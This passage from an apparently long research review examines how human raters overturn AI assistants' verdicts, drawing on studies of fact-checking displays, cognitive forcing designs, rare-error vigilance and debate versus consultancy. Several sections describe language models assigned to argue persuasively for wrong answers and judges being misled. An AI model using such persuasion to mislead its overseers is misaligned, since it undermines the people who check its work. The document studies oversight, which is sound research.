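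The low-confidence questions were also unusual. On the full set of 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9 percent, and a majority of unassisted people were right on 49.9 percent. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe could therefore beat the model's accuracy by at most about nine percentage points.

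### People who outperformed their assistant

Raters who only copy an assistant can at best match its accuracy. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reports a 2022 experiment in which people using a chatbot that was weak by today's standards clearly did better than the chatbot alone. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialist subjects. Another answered questions about a 5,000-word story, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read it.

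| Accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The participants said they did a lot of checking. On the exam questions, they asked the chatbot for individual facts before asking for an answer. They also gave it each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time so that it couldn't just stay consistent with its earlier answers. On the stories, they asked for quotations and then searched the text for them. They learned to trust the chatbot on facts and distrust its arithmetic.

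Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and offered a simpler explanation for the results on the exam questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. People who exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot were less likely to be right, which is surprising if cross-examination made them accurate.

By a rough calculation, this strategy could have been enough to produce the accuracy gain. Each question had four options, so people who scored 57 percent alone might have known about 43 answers in 100 and guessed the rest. If they had taken the chatbot's answer whenever they would have guessed, and it was right on 57 percent of those questions, they would have scored about 76 percent. They scored 75.4 percent. For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72 percent, about five points below the actual score.

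The calculation assumes that the chatbot did as well on questions people couldn't answer as on the others. It probably did worse on those, in which case deference would explain less of the gain. The link between long conversations and wrong answers is also weak evidence, since people probably talked longer about harder questions. So participants may well have benefited from checking, but the exam scores don't prove it.

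The experiment was also small. Only four people's answers counted for each task, because the researchers excluded one participant per task who had done far better alone than the others. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn when to trust the chatbot. Raters rarely get such feedback in real work.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment designed to make the "answer if you know, otherwise defer" strategy fail. They asked 192 people two-choice questions about medicine, law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Few participants would know the answers, and people working alone were right only 55 percent of the time. Each participant answered four questions, chosen so that the chatbot's initial guess was right on three. Participants could then question the chatbot as they liked, and half also read prepared arguments for both answers.

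After these conversations, people were right 71 percent of the time, significantly less often than the chatbot's 75 percent. They ended with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5 percent) where the chatbot's guess had been wrong. These figures imply that they ended without the right answer in about 18 percent of the cases where its guess had been right. Because the chatbot's right guesses outnumbered its wrong ones three to one, people would have had to correct more than about 54 percent of the wrong ones to make up for that loss and beat it.

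Recchia and colleagues read the conversations in the 72 successful cases. In 20 of them, the chatbot had changed its answer and now supported the right one, so the participant may only have accepted its advice. In 40, the participant got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from different replies, or both. Most of the rest seem to have been accidents, such as choosing the opposite of the intended answer. People therefore worked out the right answer despite a wrong guess in about one case in five (40 of 192). Counting every overturned guess would almost double that rate.

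### Reviewing debt cases with cited evidence

In a more recent study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave people an assistant that made checking easier. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the other side without a trial. Court staff first have to confirm that the paperwork meets several legal requirements. The researchers' assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, marks each requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", gives a short explanation, and quotes the passages or tables it relied on. The reviewer can open the original page with the quoted text highlighted.

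Sixty-six law students, randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, reviewed real cases from Los Angeles after 80 minutes of training. The reference label was the majority view of three trained annotators. Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and spent 25.9 percent less time on each one.

Worledge and colleagues also scored the AI alone. Averaged over the seven requirements, the unassisted students were right about 88 percent of the time, the AI 93 percent, and the students with the AI 94 percent. The assisted students beat the AI on six of the seven requirements, usually by one or two points. This lead was not statistically significant, and one this small could also come from errors in the reference labels.

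These accuracy figures can be misleading because most of the paperwork was in order. Only 89 of the 1,428 requirements that each group judged had defects, so someone who approved everything without opening a file would also have scored about 94 percent.

Based on the published rates, unassisted students found about 67 of the 89 defects and raised about 140 false alarms, while assisted students found about 75 defects and raised about 75 false alarms. Most of the gain came from approving valid paperwork that the unassisted students had wrongly rejected. But the assisted students also found more defects, which they could not have done by approving everything. The biggest improvement was in cases where the creditor had requested more money than its original complaint allowed. Students found 61 percent of these defects alone and 94 percent with the assistant, although there were only 18 of them.

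The students caught most of the AI's mistakes, so they did not simply copy it, but they caught slightly fewer than unassisted students avoided on the same requirements. They therefore over-relied on the AI a little. They may still have outperformed it, because that depends on how *w* compares with *c*, not with unassisted accuracy. If they caught at least half of the AI's errors and finished a point ahead of it, they can have overturned only about 3 to 7 percent of its correct recommendations.

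The time savings are compatible with checking. Assisted students spent about 37 seconds on each requirement, much longer than it takes to click on a recommendation, while the others spent about 49. They saved the most time on requirements that meant searching many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of the last payment. A highlighted quotation should help most with these, because confirming a date is much quicker than finding it. However, the website recorded only decisions, times and confidence ratings. A log of the quotations each student opened would have shown more directly how often they checked.

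The students were also new to this work and had up to ten minutes per case, while court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four. People with less time might open fewer quotations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court that could also show whether reviewers stop checking as they get used to the assistant.

### Results from hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

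People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. That loss was 0.54 in experiments where the AI alone did better than people alone, but where people did better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46.

When the AI is more accurate than the people it helps, always deferring to it would match its accuracy. If people score lower than the AI, they changed more right verdicts to wrong than wrong verdicts to right. They may also have accepted many of the AI's mistakes, so their problem was choosing which verdicts to overturn rather than deferring too little on every item.

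Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In experiments they cite, an AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of several tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it every time. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors.

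This is discouraging for AI-assisted grading, because developers most want help where the AI is already better than the rater. Grading also resembles the tasks on which combinations of people and AI did worst. Combinations fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.27 when people chose from fixed options, and beat it by 0.19 when people created something, though that gain could be due to chance. But the experiments covered many kinds of work, and few resembled grading AI output. Using the better of two measured scores as the benchmark also makes combinations look slightly worse than they are, because the higher score is more likely to have been raised by luck.

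Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers that return a label, and there was some reason to hope newer systems would work better with people. Recchia and colleagues note that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall loss or gain. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates that team's earlier analysis with 420 papers, covering only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It again finds that people with AI do better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI does better alone, by 0.35. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces this loss to 0.20.

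The update also finds that AI improves people's performance more when the AI is better at the task than they are. This pattern would appear whether people deferred to the AI or checked its output before accepting it. People gained more when the AI explained its output, and when they and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments being compared also differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations.

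AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different company, agreed with 83 percent of the final decisions about which papers to include, and most disagreements arose because it couldn't open the full text. It also checked the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes for 30 papers and found no errors, though Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the two systems could make the same mistakes.

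A more serious limit is that most researchers never tested the AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include that test, so for the rest, nobody can tell whether the participants would have done better by copying the AI's answers.

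## How display, order of judgment and practice affect overturning

Raters may overturn more or fewer of an assistant's verdicts depending on how much of its work they see and when they see it. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues tested display thoroughly by presenting one assistant's work in nine ways and measuring how well people and the AI each did alone.

### One assistant, nine displays

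The raters checked sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a typical example, Gemini explains that phosphorus and nitrogen make algae grow in lakes, and the rater decides whether "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" is accurate. The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

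On all 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7 percent of the time and individual people 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, and a majority vote of several people was right 71.3 percent. The researchers focused on these sentences because people already beat the AI on them.

New raters then worked under ten conditions. One group had no help. Another saw the AI's web searches and their results, and a third saw those plus the quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, judgments and confidence. The last group saw the two opposing reports of a debate. The table gives the share of correct answers on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

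| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45 percent is calculated from the other figures in its row. The paper's text gives the unassisted accuracy as 67.3 percent, and the separate figures for right and wrong verdicts combine to almost exactly that, so the 69.3 percent in a chart caption is probably a mistake.

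Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments scored about 15 points higher than the unassisted group where the AI was right, and slightly more than 15 points lower where it was wrong. Because the AI was right on three-fifths of the sentences, they scored 2.5 points higher overall, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

Raters who saw only search results and quotations were eight points more accurate where the AI was right and did no worse where it was wrong. They were the only group whose overall accuracy rose significantly. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI's searches may have found useful sources even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

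Raters who saw the AI's judgment beside a confidence label of "low" still did significantly worse than the unassisted group on sentences the AI got wrong. Raters who saw a judgment with neither reasoning nor confidence also did worse on these sentences, but the difference could be due to chance.

The debate group scored 64.9 percent, not significantly different from working alone. Its members did not over-rely on the AI, but they did not benefit from its correct answers. They may have ignored the reports, which were twice as long as any other display. Also, nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. Recchia and colleagues likewise found no significant evidence that prepared arguments for both answers helped people tell a chatbot's correct guesses from its wrong ones.

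Sources can also give people a reason to doubt an answer. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) said they became more confident when they saw and checked ChatGPT's sources, and less confident when links were broken or ChatGPT changed its answer. Even so, the participant's final answer agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in nine of the 13 cases where that first answer was wrong.

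### From accuracy to overturn rates

Jain and colleagues report accuracy, which can be converted into an overturn rate because a rater who disagrees with the AI has only one other label to choose. The overturn rate is 100% minus the raters' accuracy where the AI was right, and equals their accuracy where it was wrong. The conversion is slightly off because "Can't confidently assess" counted as an incorrect answer.

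Raters who saw the reasoning and judgments therefore overturned about 14 percent of the AI's right verdicts and 45 percent of its wrong ones, or 26 percent overall. By the same calculation, raters who could not see the verdicts unknowingly disagreed with the AI on 42 percent of the sentences when they had no help and 38 percent when they had search results and quotations. Showing people the AI's judgments moved them much closer to its verdicts than showing them its sources did.

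Some of that movement was selective. If raters had copied the AI's verdict on a random half of the sentences and judged the rest as they would have alone, they would have overturned about 14 percent of its right verdicts, as they actually did, but only 30 percent of its wrong ones. They overturned 45 percent of the wrong ones, so they must have been able to tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent, whether from the AI's reasoning or their own knowledge.

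The advantage of search results and quotations is also less certain than its p-value of 0.023 suggests. With nine displays compared, there was up to about a one-in-five chance that at least one would reach that level even if none had any effect. This display was significantly better than debate and than judgments with confidence, but not significantly better than the other displays.

Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus for accuracy. Raters with search results and quotations scored 72.4 percent and unassisted raters 68.9 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from about 61 to 67 percent. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments still did much worse than that, so lack of motivation probably isn't the only reason they followed wrong verdicts.

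The fact-checkers took longer with every kind of help than without it, and longest when they saw only search results. They may have spent the extra time opening websites and reading sources they would not have found alone. But in the debt cases that Worledge and colleagues studied, highlighted quotations made reviewers faster.

### Sending people only the doubtful items

Developers can let the AI's verdict stand when its confidence is high and ask people to judge the rest, instead of showing them every verdict. Jain and colleagues call this confidence-based hybridization. With the confidence threshold at 62 percent, the AI decided 1,638 sentences and the majority vote of unassisted people decided the other 280. Overall accuracy was 89.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone, a statistically significant net gain of about 30 sentences.

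When people had search results and quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent. If the AI decided the same 1,638 sentences, those people must have been right on about 85 percent of the others, compared with 73.3 percent for individual raters with the same display. Majority voting probably explains part of that difference, but practice may explain some of it too, because the researchers had opened this experiment to everyone who had taken part before. The two-point improvement therefore can't be credited to the quotations alone.

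The AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, but routing gave raters no chance to overturn roughly 125 of those mistakes because the AI's confidence was above the threshold. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which can make a method look better than it would on new material. This is somewhat less of a concern because a range of thresholds below 74 percent also beat the AI alone.

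Which display is best also depends on which items are sent to people. Showing judgments helps most where the AI is right, so it helps more as the AI's accuracy rises. If raters kept overturning right and wrong verdicts at the rates in the table, those shown the reasoning and judgments would do better than those shown only sources once the AI was right on more than about 74 percent of the items. Above about 76 percent, the AI alone would do better than both groups. Raters would probably behave differently on easier items, but the calculation suggests that showing judgments would be the best option only within a narrow range of AI accuracy.

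### What changes with practice

In a later wave, Jain and colleagues again invited their whole pool of raters, many of whom had experience with this or similar tasks. Unassisted individuals scored 82.7 percent on all the sentences, up from 75.1, and 74.1 percent on the 280 low-confidence ones, up from 67.3 in the previous wave.

Search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference to accuracy on the low-confidence sentences. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's judgments and confidence, were 70.0 percent accurate, significantly worse than unassisted raters. After routing and majority voting, overall accuracy was 90.3 percent with unassisted raters, 90.5 percent with raters who saw search results and quotations, and 88.9 percent with raters who saw everything. This comparison is fairer than the one between 89.3 and 91.3 percent because all the groups came from the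 same experienced pool.

Practised raters may have learned to find good sources themselves, which would make the assistant less useful to them. But the study did not follow the same people over time, and those who chose to return may have been better raters from the start. Returning raters could also work under more than one condition in the later wave, so someone might have learned from one display before working without it. A developer who tests a display on newcomers should still retest it once those raters have experience.

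People can also learn to check AI work better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in two. A passing check served as a kind of favourable verdict, although there was no label to overturn. One program with a hidden defect ignored refunds it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example could miss the problem, but entering a charge and an equal refund would show that the balance was not zero.

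Participants fixed 28 percent of the hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 percent in the second. In the second half, their checks more often tested the actual requirements and they were better at recognizing what the results meant, though they were no more likely to make additional checks. They had also learned that passing code could be wrong, because they had seen how their first three solutions performed. One participant suspected "a trap" and checked more thoroughly from then on.

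Knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. There was no such relationship with experience using AI agents. But the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

People may find it hard to judge an item independently once they have seen an AI's verdict. One remedy is to hide the verdict until they have recorded their own. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a procedure that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think it through.

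*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such procedures on 199 online participants. They saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended what to remove and what to add, and explained its advice with estimates of carbohydrates and flavour. On a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and recommended removing another one.

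In the first-verdict design, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these three designs with two ordinary displays that showed the advice at once. The table shows how often participants removed the correct ingredient. The figures for right advice are estimates from the other two rows.

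| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | About 40% | About 72% | About 67% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the advice was wrong, participants followed it 64 percent of the time if they saw it immediately and 48 percent of the time with a forcing design. Almost all of the extra overturning led to correct answers, because participants chose a different wrong ingredient about equally often in both groups. But participants with forcing designs still did far worse on these questions than people without AI.

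Overall accuracy hardly changed. The estimates suggest that participants also rejected somewhat more good advice, which cancelled out most of the improvement. If that estimate is right, gaining 19 points where the AI is wrong and losing about five where it is right would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79 percent of the time. The five-point loss is an imprecise estimate, so the true threshold could be well above or below that.

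The experiment also gives no particular reason to choose the first-verdict design, because the three forcing designs did not differ measurably. Participants rated them as more complex than the ordinary displays. The designs also take time. The session of 26 questions took 15 minutes on average, or about 35 seconds per question, so a 30-second wait would be a long delay. A compulsory first verdict makes raters do the whole job before getting any help, so they would lose much of the benefit of quotations that save a long search.

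Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the designs worked equally well for everyone. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more if an answer counted as correct only when both ingredients were right. If only the ingredient to remove was scored, the designs also helped people who are less fond of such work, whose accuracy rose from 9 to 26 percent when the AI's advice was wrong.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several forcing designs on plans and responses written by language models, and measured how often participants missed errors. They missed errors least often with a design called Assumptions and most often with one called WhatIf. The difference was significant but small, and neither design differed significantly from having no forcing function. None of the designs significantly changed how often people questioned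 error-free output. The results suggest that a prompt to stop and think also needs to direct people to the likely mistakes.

That study did not test requiring people to give their own verdict before seeing the AI's. Dong and colleagues did collect experts' scores before showing them a language model's scores. But no group saw the model's scores from the start, so the results can't show how much scoring blind first protected the experts from the model's influence or made them reluctant to accept good corrections.

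### When mistakes are rare

As assistants improve, raters will encounter fewer wrong verdicts, and people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In one labelling experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), the average participant missed 51.1 percent of the targets when one item in ten was a target. Miss rates fell as targets became more common, while false alarms rose.

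Majority voting could not solve the problem of missed targets. If each person misses slightly more than half of the targets, a majority vote will miss slightly more than one person would, and adding voters will increase the misses further. Five raters looking for rare mistakes may therefore do no better than one.

These experiments did not use AI mistakes as targets, so they provide only indirect evidence about overturning. If the same pattern holds, raters with a very accurate assistant will overturn fewer of its wrong verdicts and fewer of its right ones. Suppose one assistant gets 100 items in 1,000 wrong and raters correct half of them, leaving 50 mistakes. A better assistant gets only 20 wrong, and raters, now less alert, correct four, leaving 16. Fewer mistakes remain with the better assistant, but the raters contribute very little. If they also overturn just 1 percent of its 980 right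 verdicts, they will introduce about ten mistakes while correcting four.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues hints that alertness can fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task containing it came immediately after such a failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they completed one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. It is consistent with Zouhar and colleagues' study, in which translators accepted fewer of the AI's marks just after it had missed planted nonsense.

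Evidence on the effect of early experience is less consistent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people's early experiences with a system strongly affect how they use it later. Yet in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people corrected AI-filled tables of emissions data, the AI's accuracy on the first three screens made no difference to how they treated the next seven. Perhaps three screens were too few for people to form an expectation, or they judged each table afresh.

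Routing low-confidence items to people could partly counteract the effect of rare mistakes, because mistakes are more common among those items. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong on 12 percent of all sentences but 40 percent of the low-confidence ones. Planted errors could also make mistakes more common, and would show whether raters still catch them. Neither method helps with mistakes an AI makes confidently unless people also review a sample of its confident verdicts.

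### The reasons people give for not checking

Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 students and professionals who regularly used generative AI. They asked about times when people had accepted its output without carefully evaluating it. The interviewees said that how much they checked depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI.

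Under time pressure, interviewees cared more about finishing the task than understanding the result. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless," one said. Another used AI output directly for unimportant work but not for anything high-priority. A third checked the system's work at first and stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job. Interviewees also said that checking less saved effort and let them concentrate on other things.

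Careful checking may not be worth a rater's time if the assistant is usually right and a mistake would do little harm. But a rater may judge the stakes by a single item, while the developer plans to train a model on thousands of them. A wrong label that seems unimportant to the rater could matter more if the same mistake recurs across many items.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, apparently the same one as in *Bias in the Loop*, in which people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction required extra work. Developers who want the overturn rate to reflect people's actual judgments should therefore make it as easy to change a verdict as to keep it. In the same experiment, people with more negative attitudes towards AI changed more of its suggestions, both right and wrong, but were more accurate overall.

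Not everyone noticed when they had stopped checking. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees blamed a lack of discipline rather than awareness, but another said that when busy, they might not realize they weren't checking. A third became careful again only after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Recollections from 12 people can't show how often each reason applies, and none of the interviews was specifically about paid grading.

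The programming experiment shows why asking people to check more may not be enough. Participants went beyond the compulsory automatic check in 65 of the 71 tasks with hidden defects, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have revealed the defect. In five of those 35, they saw the evidence but did not recognize what it meant. Participants still rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect.

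## What judges do when the assistant argues for a wrong answer

Some researchers test whether people overturn an AI's verdict by assigning the assistant a wrong answer to defend as well as it can. In an experiment called *consultancy*, a single expert, either a person or an AI, argues for one of two answers to a question. The answer is assigned at random and is wrong half the time. The rater, whom these studies call the judge, usually cannot see the source material and does not know whether the expert is defending the right answer.

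Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where raters also judge an expert whose answers may sound true without being true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an everyday user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

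### What consultancy measures

Consultancy gives a clean measure of *w*, the share of wrong verdicts that judges overturn, because it produces many wrong verdicts on questions that are as hard, on average, as the rest. Falsifying verdicts at random does this too, but in consultancy each wrong verdict comes with an argument written to support it, which a falsified one often lacks.

With half the verdicts wrong, the formula for accuracy becomes simple. If *c* is again the share of right verdicts that judges overturn, then

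accuracy = 50% + (*w* − *c*) / 2

A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50 percent, and so does one who always disagrees. To do better, judges must be able to tell some right verdicts from wrong ones, either from the arguments or from what they already knew.

A consultant arguing for a wrong answer can see the text that refutes it and leave out the damaging passages, while an assistant that errs by accident might quote them. This should make the consultant's wrong verdicts harder to overturn. But a judge who expects to be misled half the time has reason to be more suspicious than a rater whose assistant is usually right.

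### Questions about stories the judge has not read

In two early studies, people who had not read the full text did not answer questions about it more accurately when they saw opposing arguments. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by Parrish and colleagues, added a round of counter-arguments.

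Michael and colleagues had more success with longer exchanges. They recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debate team, to argue and judge questions about science-fiction stories. Judges never saw the story and almost always began close to 50/50 between the two answers. The people arguing could show them short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round.

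Judges were right in 84 percent of the debates and 74 percent of the consultancies. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time, so judges overturned 60 percent of wrong verdicts (*w*). If half the consultants were wrong, the 74 percent accuracy implies that judges overturned only about 12 percent of right verdicts.

Judges overturned 87 percent of GPT-4's verdicts when it argued for a wrong answer, but also 26 percent when it argued for the right one. It quoted less than half as much of the story as human consultants did, which gave judges less reason to believe it when it was right. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could tell GPT-4 was arguing for a wrong answer when they caught it in a clumsy lie, but were left in doubt when they didn't catch one. These percentages come from only 76 consultancies, so each could be off by more than ten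 points.

The researchers also studied the sessions in which people did the arguing and the judge chose the wrong answer. In 52 percent of the mistaken consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Consultants quoted slightly more per round than debaters did, so the problem was which passages they chose. In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passage, but in 46 percent of the mistaken debates, the honest side failed to present important evidence when it was needed.

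Judges in the human consultancies were also overconfident. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50/50 and stops immediately scores −1, and one who stops immediately after giving the right answer a probability of 1 percent scores −6.6. The judges were right about three-quarters of the time, but they averaged −1.24 over about four rounds, so even without the penalty for extra rounds they would have scored no better than a judge who said 50/50. Confident mistakes must have cancelled out the benefit of their right answers.

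*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar story questions but had language models do the arguing. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and an automatic grader picked the most persuasive. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. Judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy, and 60 percent when they saw only the question and the two answers.

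Khan and colleagues blame the lower accuracy in consultancy on the consultants who argued for wrong answers. We can use the formula to set limits on *w*, the rate at which judges overturned those consultants. An accuracy of 78 percent means that *w* was 56 points higher than *c*, the rate at which judges overturned consultants who were right, so *w* was at least 56 percent. It was also below 78 percent, since judges did worse with wrong consultants than with right ones.

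Some judges questioned the models directly, while others read finished transcripts. In debates, the two groups were equally accurate. The lack of questioning therefore probably doesn't explain why the 2022 debates failed to help.

### Claims people may already have opinions about

Raters often already have an opinion about the claims they check, whereas judges have none about an obscure story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for one answer in 448 consultancies and for both answers in 448 debates.

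Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Judges gave a verdict before and after each session, so the published figures show which of the consultant's verdicts they overturned.

| Judge's first verdict | Consultant | Sessions | Verdicts overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the consultant's | Right | 135 | 10% |
| Different | Right | 83 | 25% |
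| Same as the consultant's | Wrong | 90 | 19% |
| Different | Wrong | 140 | 49% |

Overall, judges overturned 16 percent of right verdicts and 37 percent of wrong ones. When the consultant was wrong, their accuracy fell from 61 to 37 percent, which is severe over-reliance. When it was right, their accuracy rose from 62 to 84 percent, so the two effects almost cancelled out. Judges were a little more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones even when they had first disagreed with the consultant, switching to its answer 75 percent of the time if it was right and 51 percent if it was wrong.

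Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a similar experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Judges chose which of two statements about a scientific or technological development was true. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. The debater on the false side argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

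The accuracy of the 80 judges in the consultancy group fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. If about half of them faced a wrong consultant, an accuracy just below 50 percent means that *w* and *c* were nearly equal, so the group rejected right verdicts about as often as wrong ones.

Among the 92 judges who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028). Of the 54 judges who started out wrong, 19 corrected themselves, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right changed their answer. Part of the gain might come from an unlucky start, since guessing again would also have moved accuracy up towards 50 percent. But guessing would have changed right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the judges must have learned something from the debate.

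The table compares the experiments. Where a study doesn't report separate figures for consultants who argued for right and wrong answers, the last two columns show the figures implied by its overall accuracy.

| Study | Who argued | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate | Wrong verdicts overturned (*w*) | Right verdicts overturned (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% | 60% | About 12% |
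| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | 87% | 26% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% | 56–78% | 0–22% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% | 37% | 16% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% | About the same as *c* | About the same as *w* |

Debate was about ten points ahead in four of the five comparisons, although the gap in the newest experiment is small enough to be due to chance.

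The gap between *w* and *c* shrinks from about 50 points or more in the story experiments to 21 points for COVID-19 claims and roughly zero for unfamiliar technology. A plausible reason is that judges could check less and less. Software verified the quotations from the stories. For the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o worked from reference sources and cited them. In the technology experiment, Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no quotation tool and told judges not to look anything up. Khan and colleagues had warned that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent an account in which it was right.

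The experiments differed in other ways too. The judges of the stories had more training, and Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every session. Better models may also argue more convincingly for wrong answers. The data in the table are not enough to separate these explanations.

### Whose wrong verdicts judges rejected

In the COVID-19 experiment, judges overturned 49 percent of the wrong verdicts that contradicted their correct initial belief, but only 19 percent of those that matched their mistaken one. Across all consultancies, judges who started with the right answer ended up wrong 41 percent of the time if they had little confidence in it, and 27 percent of the time if they were confident.

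Rahman and colleagues also recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views of the pandemic. Pooling the published figures gives these overturn rates.

| Judges | Wrong verdicts overturned | Right verdicts overturned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 29% | 14% | 56% |
| Sceptical views | 47% | 18% | 64% |

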